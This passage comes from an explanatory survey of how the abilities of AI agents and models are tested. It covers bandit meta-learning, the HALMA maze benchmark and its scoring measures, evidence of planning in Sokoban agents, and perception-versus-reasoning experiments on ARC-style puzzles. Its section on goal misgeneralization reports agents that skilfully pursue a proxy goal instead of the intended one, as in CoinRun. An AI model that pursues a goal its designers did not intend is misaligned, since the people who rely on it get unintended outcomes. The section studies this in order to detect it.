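Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many such episodes. They then froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new episode only through its memory. The trained agent pulled arm 11 once and then went straight to the target. Two standard bandit algorithms did worse. Thompson sampling, which favours arms that are likely to be the best, searched the ordinary arms, because arm 11 is never the best. UCB, which gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often, kept trying new arms even after finding the target. Neither algorithm is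 designed for problems where one arm gives information about another, so the result doesn't show that the network explores better in general. In a related experiment, training on two-armed bandits with linked payouts made agents worse at bandits with independent ones.

The experiment is also a weak test of generalization, because there are only ten possible targets and training would have covered them all. The network received each payout as a separate category rather than a quantity, so it could have learned ten unrelated rules such as "after 0.2, pull arm 2". Withholding target 7 during training would not solve this, because the network would then have no way to work out what 0.7 meant.

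Another experiment by Wang and colleagues tested an agent on pictures from a set of 1,000 that it had never seen in training. The agent saw two pictures, one of which earned a reward and the other a penalty, and chose between them up to ten times while their positions changed at random. Its first choice could only be a guess, but a successful agent always picked the rewarded picture from the second choice on. With the best network and settings, 43 per cent of training runs produced such an agent.

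### HALMA's objective and its three measures

HALMA tests exploration and planning in the same maze, through its repeated trials. If trial $i$ lasts $\ell_i$ moves and an episode has $N$ trials, the agent's objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,\ell_1+\dots+\ell_{i-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{\ell_i-1} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right]$$

This is the discounted reward from the description of the game, with the moves grouped by trial. The inner sum covers one trial, and the factor in front discounts it for the moves made in earlier trials.

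Xie and colleagues do not score agents by dividing this quantity by the oracle's, because it is strongly nonlinear in the number of moves. They use three simpler measures, each averaged over episodes:

$$\rho_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{valid moves}}{\sum_i \ell_i}\right], \qquad \rho_g = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{trials that reach the goal}}{N}\right], \qquad \rho_p = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\ell^{*}_i}{\ell_i}\right]$$

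These are the valid-move ratio, the goal-reaching rate and the efficiency ratio. In the last one, $\ell^{*}_i$ is the number of moves the oracle agent needs in trial $i$. By Xie and colleagues' count, the oracle takes 8 moves in the first trial of their example maze and, by merging moves, 5 in each later one. Here is an invented agent in the same maze:

| Trial | Agent's moves | Valid moves | Reached the goal? | Oracle's moves | Oracle's moves ÷ agent's |
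|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | Yes | 8 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | Yes | 5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Yes | 5 | 0.625 |

Its valid-move ratio is 33/38, or 86.8 per cent. Its goal-reaching rate is 100 per cent, and its efficiency ratio is 50.8 per cent, the average of the last column.

The efficiency figure depends on which oracle length is used, because the original formula does not index that length by trial. Using a separate length for each trial is the natural reading because it gives the oracle exactly 100 per cent. Using the merged length of 5 throughout would give the agent 45.8 per cent and the oracle 87.5 per cent, while using the exploring length of 8 throughout would give the agent 73.3 per cent and the oracle 140 per cent.

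Even on this reading, efficiency can exceed 100 per cent. An agent that skips the crossings in its first trial and guesses correctly can finish in five moves and score 8/5. The published results suggest that agents did sometimes take fewer moves than the oracle. In new mazes from a random split, the simplest agent has an efficiency ratio of 54.91 per cent but a goal-reaching rate of 51.00 per cent. Agents that never reached the goal have an efficiency of exactly zero, so failed trials apparently count as zero. In that case, average efficiency could exceed the goal-reaching rate only if some successful trials scored more than 100 per cent.

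### What each measure misses

An agent that moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares would have a perfect valid-move ratio but never reach the goal. A jump into a dead end also counts as a success if no wall blocks it.

An agent can have a high goal-reaching rate despite a bad strategy. Each trial allows 200 moves, so an agent can ignore every hint, back out of one dead end after another and still get full credit. The limit of 500 moves per episode is somewhat stricter, since an agent must average no more than 50 moves per trial to finish all ten. That is still over six times what the oracle needs for its first trial in the example maze. Xie and colleagues suspect that their agents with memory often reached the goal by learning to recover from dead ends after missing hints.

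Only the efficiency ratio, then, bears on the agent's strategy, but it combines exploration and planning in one number. Consider two more invented agents in the same maze:

| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Efficiency ratio | Discounted goal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores perfectly but never merges moves | 8 | 8 | 8 | 75% | 147 |
| Wanders at first, then plans perfectly | 32 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 48 |

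The two agents have the same efficiency even though their weaknesses are opposite. Their training objective does distinguish them, because a slow first trial delays every later reward. Reporting the first trial separately would too.

Errors in perception or comparison also lower efficiency, because failed jumps and detours add moves. Suppose one agent knows that it should stop at crossings but misreads a digit, overshoots and needs 16 moves to reach the goal. Another reads every digit correctly but ignores the hints, and also needs 16. Both score 50 per cent for the trial, though only the second has a bad strategy. High efficiency over many new mazes is good evidence that an agent has all three abilities, but low efficiency is evidence of an algorithmic failure only if the tester knows that the agent can read and compare the digits.

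### Whether agents without a planner learn to plan

A model-based agent is built with a model of its environment and a procedure for searching through possible futures. A model-free agent is built with neither, and training strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward. Researchers have long argued about whether efficient model-free agents look ahead or have just learned many good habits.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) studied the question mainly through Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Because the whole board is visible, Sokoban tests planning with almost no exploration. The paper's agent, DRC, is a recurrent network that repeats the same computation several times before each move. After a billion training steps it solved 99 per cent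 of new levels, while I2A, an agent with a built-in way of simulating the future, solved 84 per cent.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" looked for signs of planning in an agent that played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller version of the network did 33.5 points worse. The best evidence of planning came from making the agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move. It learned nothing new about the board in that time, yet it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, so the extra computation must have helped.

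Xie and colleagues thought it was still speculative to say that such agents had discovered general strategies, because nobody had tested them on tasks with a rich structure and little training experience. Guez and colleagues trained agents on up to 900,000 levels, whereas HALMA provides 100 mazes. The agents that Guez and colleagues trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels.

Behaviour alone couldn't rule out that the agent was relying on clever habits rather than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They supplied the board in symbolic form, so the agent had no images to interpret.

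First, they trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate, as expected if the agent were improving its plan.

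The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples. On some boards, the probes showed a short route, which was replaced by a longer one when it turned out to be impossible. The routes also seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, a method called bidirectional search.

A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probe's vector for a direction or for "never" to the agent's internal activity at particular squares. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with vectors from random probes.

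| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the only other route. The box interventions in the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors rarely worked there and trained ones usually did.

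In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the procedure itself in a similar network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, or layers of activity spread across the board, store future moves. Stopping these channels from carrying information between steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Part of that difference arises because the first group is larger, but doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share by 41.3 per cent. The network's weights extend a route square by square from both ends. At an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

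In one experiment, the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it could keep longer routes stable, and it solved a 40 × 40 level. A tester who had seen only a failure on the large board might have concluded that the agent had no general method, when it had one that weakened over long distances.

Testers can also misread the benefit of extra thinking time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The agent probably learned to solve the medium levels without the extra time, so a smaller benefit does not necessarily mean less planning.

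More recent work has mostly examined how widely these methods apply. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for hidden planning in three families of language models. In all three, information about future output became readable by probes as the models grew. But changing that information inside the network changed the output only at particular scales and in particular architectures. Relying on probes alone would therefore have exaggerated how much the models planned.

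In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned. Du and Chung had divided the work of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings. The research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of these but missed the bidirectional search. This result only modestly supports the original findings, because Chung worked on both studies and the research agents' underlying models may have been trained on the 2025 paper, although the agents had no web access.

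So model-free training can produce a real planner, at least in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. DRC has an unusual advantage in Sokoban because its internal activity is laid out as a grid that matches the board. A HALMA agent never sees a board and would have to build something like one from the digits before searching for a route.

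### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also perceive, reason and plan well but still earn a low reward because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It isn't one of Xie and colleagues' three levels, but in test scores it can look like a failure at any of them.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

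Reward alone can fail to show whether an agent understands its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that picked at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. When Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was. In the original version, running to the end and collecting the coin always earned the same reward, so training favoured neither goal.

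A tester can find out which kind of failure has occurred by scoring the agent on the goal it may have learned by mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well agents pursue a proxy goal that the researchers never rewarded. It also measures performance on levels where the true goal and the proxy lead to the same behaviour. An agent that scores well on both measures, but poorly on the true goal when the two goals conflict, has the skills but is using them to pursue the wrong goal.

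Agents may have definite preferences even about objects they have never encountered. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

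They then gave each object a score $r$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

As in the tests of transitivity, each object gets one score, but here the score represents what an agent wants instead of what it believes. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents weren't moving at random, even though training had never required them to choose between those objects.

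Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Agents also kept favouring features of their first goal after training on a second goal without them, so two agents with the same final task could pursue different goals in a new maze. Brown and Young fitted a simple model only to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so the preference for shape in particular may not hold elsewhere.

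A similar test would be easy to add to HALMA. In its mazes the hints always lead to the goal, so an agent may have learned to follow hints rather than seek the goal. Suppose a tester puts the agent at a crossing where the panel shows that the goal is two squares to the right and the nearest wall on that side is four squares away. Those digits are enough to work out that a jump of two will reach the goal. If the tester changes the hint to point left and the agent follows it, its efficiency will fall. But if the same agent jumps straight to the goal when there is no hint, it can read the digits and make the right move, so its mistake comes from what it has learned to pursue.

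## Testing the levels in sequence by supplying the lower ones

The test with the misleading hint needs a second trial without the hint to show that the agent can read the digits and reach the goal. Any test of a higher level needs a similar check of the lower ones. If an agent jumps past a crossing, the tester must rule out a misread digit before concluding that the agent doesn't know 3 is less than 5. The tester must also rule out perceptual and conceptual errors before blaming wasted moves on a bad strategy. Xie and colleagues build this order into their definitions, in which conceptual generalization assumes that the agent already has basic concepts such as "a red 5".

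Supplying the correct output of a lower level rules that level out as the cause of a failure. If an agent still fails a maze when it receives the labels "red 3" and "red 5" in place of handwritten digits, misreading the digits can't be the cause. A separate digit-reading test might show that the agent reads 90 per cent of digits correctly, but not whether it read the digits correctly in the maze where it failed.

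### From gains to causes

The method is to run the same mazes several times and give the agent more help each time. In the first run, it sees the panel as an image. In the second, it gets the correct labels. In the third, it also gets the relations, such as that 3 is less than 5 and that a jump of 2 + 3 covers a distance of 5. Only exploration and planning are then left for the agent to do. Here are invented results for one agent:

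| What the agent receives | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.06 | – |
| Correct labels | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Correct labels and relations | 0.80 | 0.30 |

It is tempting to read the gains as causes, so that perception accounts for 0.44 of the agent's failures, concepts for 0.30 and strategy for the remaining 0.20. But the gains depend on the order of the help. Suppose the agent succeeds only when all three levels work, and that they work independently with probabilities $p$, $c$ and $a$. Then

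$$p \times c \times a = 0.06, \qquad c \times a = 0.50, \qquad a = 0.80$$

which gives $p = 0.12$, $c = 0.625$ and $a = 0.80$. If the tester had supplied the relations first, success would have risen only to 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.096. The gain from relations would then be less than 0.04 instead of 0.30, although the agent is just as bad at comparing digits. Knowing that 3 is less than 5 is little use to an agent that usually misreads the 3.

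The three probabilities don't depend on the order, but they do depend on the levels being independent: a failure at one level must be no more likely when another fails, and supplying one level must not change how well the others work. Both conditions may fail in HALMA. Large digits are rare in training, so an agent may be bad at both reading and comparing them, and failures at both levels would then cluster in the same mazes. Labels may also be easier to compare than digits read from an image. If the agent compares labels correctly 62.5 per cent of the time but digits it has read from an image only 30 per cent of the time, then $p$ is 0.25, about twice the original estimate.

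HALMA agents pose a further problem, because a network built to take images can't take labels. The tester has to train another agent on labels, so the gain is measured between two agents with different experience. Vision-language models accept both images and text, so they avoid this problem and are better subjects for the method.

### Failures with more than one remedy

Chia, Toh and colleagues (2024), in *PuzzleVQA*, used a version of this method on 2,000 simple puzzles about colours, numbers, shapes and sizes. They gave models a correct description of the picture, then the pattern behind it, and then the steps for applying the pattern. They called the results an optimistic upper bound. Toh, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?*, gave later models the description and then the pattern. GPT-4o's average score rose from 46.8 per cent to 70.1 with the description and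 89.8 with the pattern as well. Under the same three conditions, o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 66.2, 88.6 and 94.8.

Those averages combine very different cases. On shape puzzles, the description raised o1's score only from 54.5 to 55.5 per cent, and the pattern then raised it to 100. On puzzles that combined colour and size, the description raised it from 30 to 99 per cent, and the pattern then lowered it to 94. The pattern hurt GPT-4-Turbo more, lowering its score on colour and shape puzzles from 81 to 64.5 per cent. A correct explanation can't create a gap in a model's knowledge, so the model must have used the extra text badly. A small gain from a substitution therefore doesn't prove that the level was already working.

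Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried to repair failures of perception and failures of reasoning separately. They tested four vision-language models on 17 benchmarks, with 200 questions from each. To repair perception, they had a stronger model describe the image without seeing the question, and the original model answered with the help of that description. To repair reasoning, they had the original model write the description and the stronger one answer from it.

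If success required both levels, as in the calculation above, better perception would fix only the failures in which reasoning already worked, and better reasoning only those in which perception already worked, so the two repairs would never fix the same failure. But the averages that Yang and colleagues report imply that both repairs worked, each on its own, for roughly 40 per cent of the repairable failures. A strong reasoner can sometimes work out a detail that a vague description leaves out, and a clear description can make the inference easy enough for a weak reasoner. Some of the overlap is probably luck, because each failure had several chances of repair and many questions were multiple choice.

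Whether better perception or better reasoning fixed more failures depended on the model as well as the benchmark. On a broad test called MME, better reasoning fixed more failures in two small Qwen models, while better perception fixed more in Google's Gemma 3. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, better perception fixed more failures in all four models.

### Describing each image before reasoning

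François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the best-known collection of abstract visual puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Models did poorly on puzzles that people found easy, so many researchers took the low scores as evidence of weak reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected that the models often failed to recognize the objects in the grids.

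In the two-stage setup, a vision-language model first described each image separately, so its descriptions could not contain clues from comparing images. Then a model received all the images along with the descriptions and solved the puzzle. For comparison, the same model also solved the puzzles in one stage, from the images alone.

The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees drawings that share a concept and others that lack it, then decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects activate a board, then decides whether other combinations would activate it or whether there is too little information to tell.

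| Puzzles | Model | Images only (%) | With its own descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.00 | 73.00 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.00 | 34.50 |

Each model made these gains using its own descriptions, mistakes included. Correct descriptions might have helped more, so in a further test on ACRE, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions while LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, still did the reasoning. The score rose from 34.5 to 82.5 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4o working alone from the images. Help with perception thus closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models.

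This is strong evidence that LLaVA-1.5 could reason about ACRE much better than its original score suggested. But the experiment did not include the reverse combination, in which GPT-4o reasons from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions without seeing the images. If that also scored well, improving either the descriptions or the reasoning could close much of the gap, as Yang and colleagues found for many failures.

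### Counting errors from the earliest step

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and attributed each failure to the first step that went wrong. The four steps were perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test image, and applying the rule. The table combines the two perception steps into one category and the two reasoning steps into another. Its last column is the number of reasoning errors divided by the number of puzzles without a recorded perception error.

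| Puzzles and input | Puzzles checked | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Reasoning failure rate after correct perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 50 | 39 | 5 | 45% |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 50 | 24 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 100 | 32 | 6 | 9% |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 100 | 13 | 14 | 16% |
| ACRE, images only | 50 | 32 | 6 | 33% |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 50 | 25 | 7 | 28% |
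| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 0 | 9 | 18% |

With images only, perception accounts for 103 of the 120 errors. But the counting method favours perception, because when a model misreads the examples, only a perception error is recorded, even if the model would also have failed to find the rule. Improving perception exposes some of these hidden failures. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell by 15 when the model had descriptions, but reasoning errors rose by 8, so it solved only 7 more puzzles.

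The last column is less vulnerable to this problem. It shows that GPT-4o failed about half of the Mini-ARC puzzles it perceived correctly, so its reasoning was poor too, even though perception usually failed first. Its reasoning was much better on Bongard-LOGO. If the levels were independent, this failure rate should stay about the same on each set of puzzles as perception improves. It remains steady on Mini-ARC but falls on ACRE and rises on Bongard-LOGO, although the counts are too small to rule out chance.

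A tester can also avoid the problem by judging the reasoning against what the model reported seeing. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines reasoning accuracy in a way that allows this. If a model comparing a 3 with a 5 misreads the 3 as an 8 and concludes that the 5 is smaller, the tester counts a perception error but gives full credit for the comparison, because 5 is less than 8.

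Describing a grid as "a green L above a yellow dot" already groups the cells into objects, which is part of finding the rule in a puzzle about moving objects. Wang and colleagues' prompts told the model to look for features that people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. They attribute the entire gain from the model's own descriptions to better perception because each description covers only one image, but some of the gain may come from this grouping.

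The method would be even harder to apply to HALMA, where the relation between two digits lies within a single panel. The description "the wall is two squares beyond the crossing" is true of the panel but already includes the result of comparing the digits. A fair description would have to list only the digits. Writing descriptions also gives a model more text to work with, and the experiment has no control in which the model puts the same effort into something else.

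The models were old, too. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so their scores say little about the models of late 2026.

### Right rules and wrong answers

Another way to separate the levels is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced these tasks, which cover 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different" and are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 solved 25 per cent of them.

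By 2025, OpenAI's o3 could solve 77.1 per cent of the tasks when it received each grid as rows of numbers, but only 5.6 per cent when it received images. People solved 73 per cent from images. The substitution method would suggest that o3's weakness is almost entirely perceptual.

The rules the models stated complicate this conclusion. Beger and colleagues judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong. When o3 worked from images and could use Python on them, it stated the intended rule on 40 per cent of tasks but produced the right grid on only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. These models often identified the concept but couldn't apply it accurately. Getting the size of the grid wrong was a common error.

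With text input, by contrast, the scores overstated how often models found the intended rule. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. Those numbers were arbitrary codes, and the colours had no order in the picture. Converting the image to text therefore supplied correct perception, but it also added an irrelevant ordering that a model could mistake for part of the rule.

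A model may not have used the rule it stated, but in the cases Beger and colleagues checked, over 90 per cent of the grids matched the stated rule. The human figure is less certain, because about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct grids could not be classified. Individual results are also unstable. When each model repeated 48 tasks three times, its rule fell into the same category every time on only a little over half of the tasks. A tester should therefore be wary of diagnosing a model from one failure on one puzzle.

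*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new tasks, using text only. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5 per cent. It scored 83.3 per cent on tasks about the centre of a grid and did worst on counting, "same and different" and order, at 33.3 to 40.3 per cent. Every model solved all ten test inputs on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks.

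These last concepts are close to the ones that HALMA tests, but the low scores don't show that the weakness is conceptual. Rows of numbers give the correct colour of every cell but not which cells form an object, so the model still has to work that out. Whether this counts as perception or reasoning depends on how the tester defines them.

### Newer models and evidence they fail to use

The closest thing to a replication of Wang and colleagues' work on newer models is a test of 209 picture puzzles by Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*. Each model described the puzzle and then answered it in the same response. A second model compared the description with one that people had checked. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

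| Model | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

A faulty description nearly always led to a wrong answer for GPT-4o, as expected if reasoning strictly follows perception, but it made almost no difference for the two 2026 models. They probably left out details that they still used, or that they noticed later while reasoning, so their descriptions are a poor guide to what they saw. The puzzles they described correctly are more informative, because both models still got 9 to 12 per cent of them wrong.

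Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also supplied the checked descriptions, but only to older models. GPT-4o gained 2 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the type of puzzle, while an older LLaVA model gained up to 41.7. They caution that the gains may partly reflect the advantage of working from text, so they don't treat the gains as a measure of perception alone.

A model may gain a lot from a written description even if it saw the image correctly. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on counting parts of familiar things in edited images, such as the legs of an animal with an extra leg. The model answered 4.2 per cent of the questions correctly from the images and all of them from a written description. The substitution method would attribute the whole gain of nearly 96 percentage points to perception.

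But Ding and colleagues also asked the model to draw a box around each part. On 26.5 per cent of the questions, it drew the right number of boxes and still gave the wrong answer, usually the familiar number. It had detected the extra leg but left it out of its answer. When the researchers gave the model its own boxes before asking the question, its accuracy on higher-resolution images rose from 8.1 to 29.8 per cent. The model had already found everything in the boxes, so this part of its problem was a failure to use what it had detected.

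### The case against a strict order

In HALMA, an agent's strategy affects what it sees. An agent that jumps over a crossing doesn't see the hint there, and if it does this throughout training, it may not recognize the shapes at all. A tester who then supplied correct labels might record a large gain and blame perception for a problem that began with bad exploration.

Models that work with images show something similar. o3's average score on VRIQ's natural-image puzzles rose from 55.8 to 82.7 per cent when it had tools to crop, zoom and rotate images. The tools also let it run other code, so better perception may not explain the whole gain. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has models alternate between recording what they see and reasoning about it, so an early conclusion can guide what they look at next, which a description written in advance doesn't allow.

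Reasoning can also make perception worse. Ding and colleagues also used BEAF, a collection of photographs with edited copies that each lack one object, and asked whether particular objects were present. Longer reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a set of these questions from 84.1 to 79.7 per cent. In one case, the model inferred that there was a horse because it saw a mounted police officer. InternVL3.5-8B did not get worse, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

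In some games, an agent has to explore before it can understand what its surroundings allow, which reverses the usual sequence. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, built a system for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. On 23 games not used in its design, the system reconstructed the grids perfectly, but its guesses from a single frame about what objects do were right only 6 to 50 per cent of the time. The system therefore pairs each guess with a single action that can test it.

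The task also shapes what perception learns. Xie and colleagues note that a good representation leaves out features that don't matter for the task. An agent trained on mazes where every corridor was one square long would never need to tell a 3 from a 5, and might not learn to. This would be a perceptual failure caused by the decisions the agent had to make in training. The SPACE agent had the opposite problem, since its image model learned to redraw digits without learning anything about their use in the game.

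These influences make the boundary between perception and concepts hard to place, especially for affordance, which Xie and colleagues discuss under perception but test under concepts. Their definition of conceptual generalization doesn't resolve this, because it starts from basic concepts plus some that the agent has already built on them. Under that definition, knowing that a red 5 allows a jump of five squares could be part of what perception provides.

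A tester using substitution has to decide whether affordance belongs to perception or to concepts. In the invented example, supplying correct labels raised success from 0.06 to 0.50, and adding the relations raised it to 0.80. Suppose the tester adds an intermediate step that supplies the labels and a list of the moves each digit allows, and success is 0.65. If affordance belongs to perception, the gain from perception is 0.59 and the gain from concepts is 0.15. If it belongs to concepts, the gains are 0.44 and 0.30. The agent and its results are the same in both cases, so the tester has to report exactly what each step supplied.

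## What the HALMA experiments found and how far they separate the levels

Xie and colleagues gave four of their seven agents correct labels for everything on the panel, so those agents didn't need to perceive it themselves. The other three had to read the image. The experiments date from 2020 and used very small networks, so they don't show what models can do in late 2026, but they do show how well the three-level design works in practice.

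### The seven agents

The four agents that received labels differ in memory and attention:

- The plain agent is a network with two layers of 128 units. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current panel alone.
- The memory agent adds an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one move to the next.
- The attention agent is a small Transformer. Its four layers of attention relate the items on a panel to one another, but it forgets each panel after acting on it.
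- The combined agent has both attention and an LSTM.

The three visual agents have no memory. One passes the output of a convolutional network to a plain network, another passes it to an attention network, and the third uses SPACE, the object-centred image model, in place of the convolutional network. All seven agents learned with the TD3 algorithm and assemble each move one basic action at a time.

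Earlier bandit experiments by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggested that a network with memory could learn to explore efficiently. Zambaldi and colleagues argued in 2019 that stacked attention layers let an agent reason in several steps and perhaps plan. Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether these benefits would hold when the agent had only 100 mazes to learn from. Their memory agent differs from the bandit network, which also received its own previous action and reward. The description of the HALMA agent doesn't mention these inputs.

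### Results with correct labels

Each cell in the table gives the goal-reaching rate, then the efficiency ratio, both as percentages. A dash means the agent's experience left no suitable digit pairs for the test.

| Mazes | Plain | Memory | Attention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99 / 72 | 57 / 51 | 94 / 68 | 72 / 64 |
| Random split | 51 / 55 | 58 / 45 | 83 / 58 | 54 / 40 |
| ST-1 (new surroundings) | 55 / 20 | 50 / 24 | 42 / 16 | 67 / 36 |
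| ST-2 (new colour) | 25 / 7 | 63 / 26 | 43 / 12 | 78 / 35 |
| AfT-1 | 42 / 15 | 60 / 29 | 37 / 14 | 58 / 27 |
| AfT-2 | 32 / 12 | 45 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 72 / 35 |
| AfT-3 | 7 / 1 | 100 / 52 | 25 / 6 | – |
| AfT-4 | 0 / 0 | 87 / 30 | 50 / 10 | – |
| Analogy | 35 / 12 | 48 / 22 | 42 / 14 | 42 / 22 |

The plain agent learned the training mazes almost perfectly, but it reached the goal in only half of the trials on the random split and a quarter of those on ST-2. The combined agent did worse in training but much better on ST-2, where it reached the goal in 78 per cent of trials. On the analogy test, it reached the goal in 42 per cent. Its efficiency was only 35 per cent on ST-2 and 22 per cent on the analogy test.

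Xie and colleagues conclude that no agent passed on efficiency, which the table clearly supports. Several of their other summaries fit the numbers less well:

| Claim | What the results show |
|---|---|
| Most agents do almost equally well on the training mazes and the random split | In goal-reaching, this is true of the memory agent. The attention agent drops 11 points, the combined agent 18 and the plain agent 48. Each visual agent loses at least three quarters of its training rate. |
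| Agents with an LSTM maintain or surpass their training performance on the generated tests | The memory agent exceeds its training rate for reaching the goal on four of seven tests, and the combined agent on one of five. Efficiency exceeds its training level in only one of these 12 results, by less than a point. |
| The attention agent beats the plain agent on the generated tests | It reaches the goal more often on five of the seven. |
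| The combined agent beats the others on almost all generated tests | It has the highest goal-reaching rate on three of the five tests it took, and the highest efficiency on four, once by only 0.2 points. |

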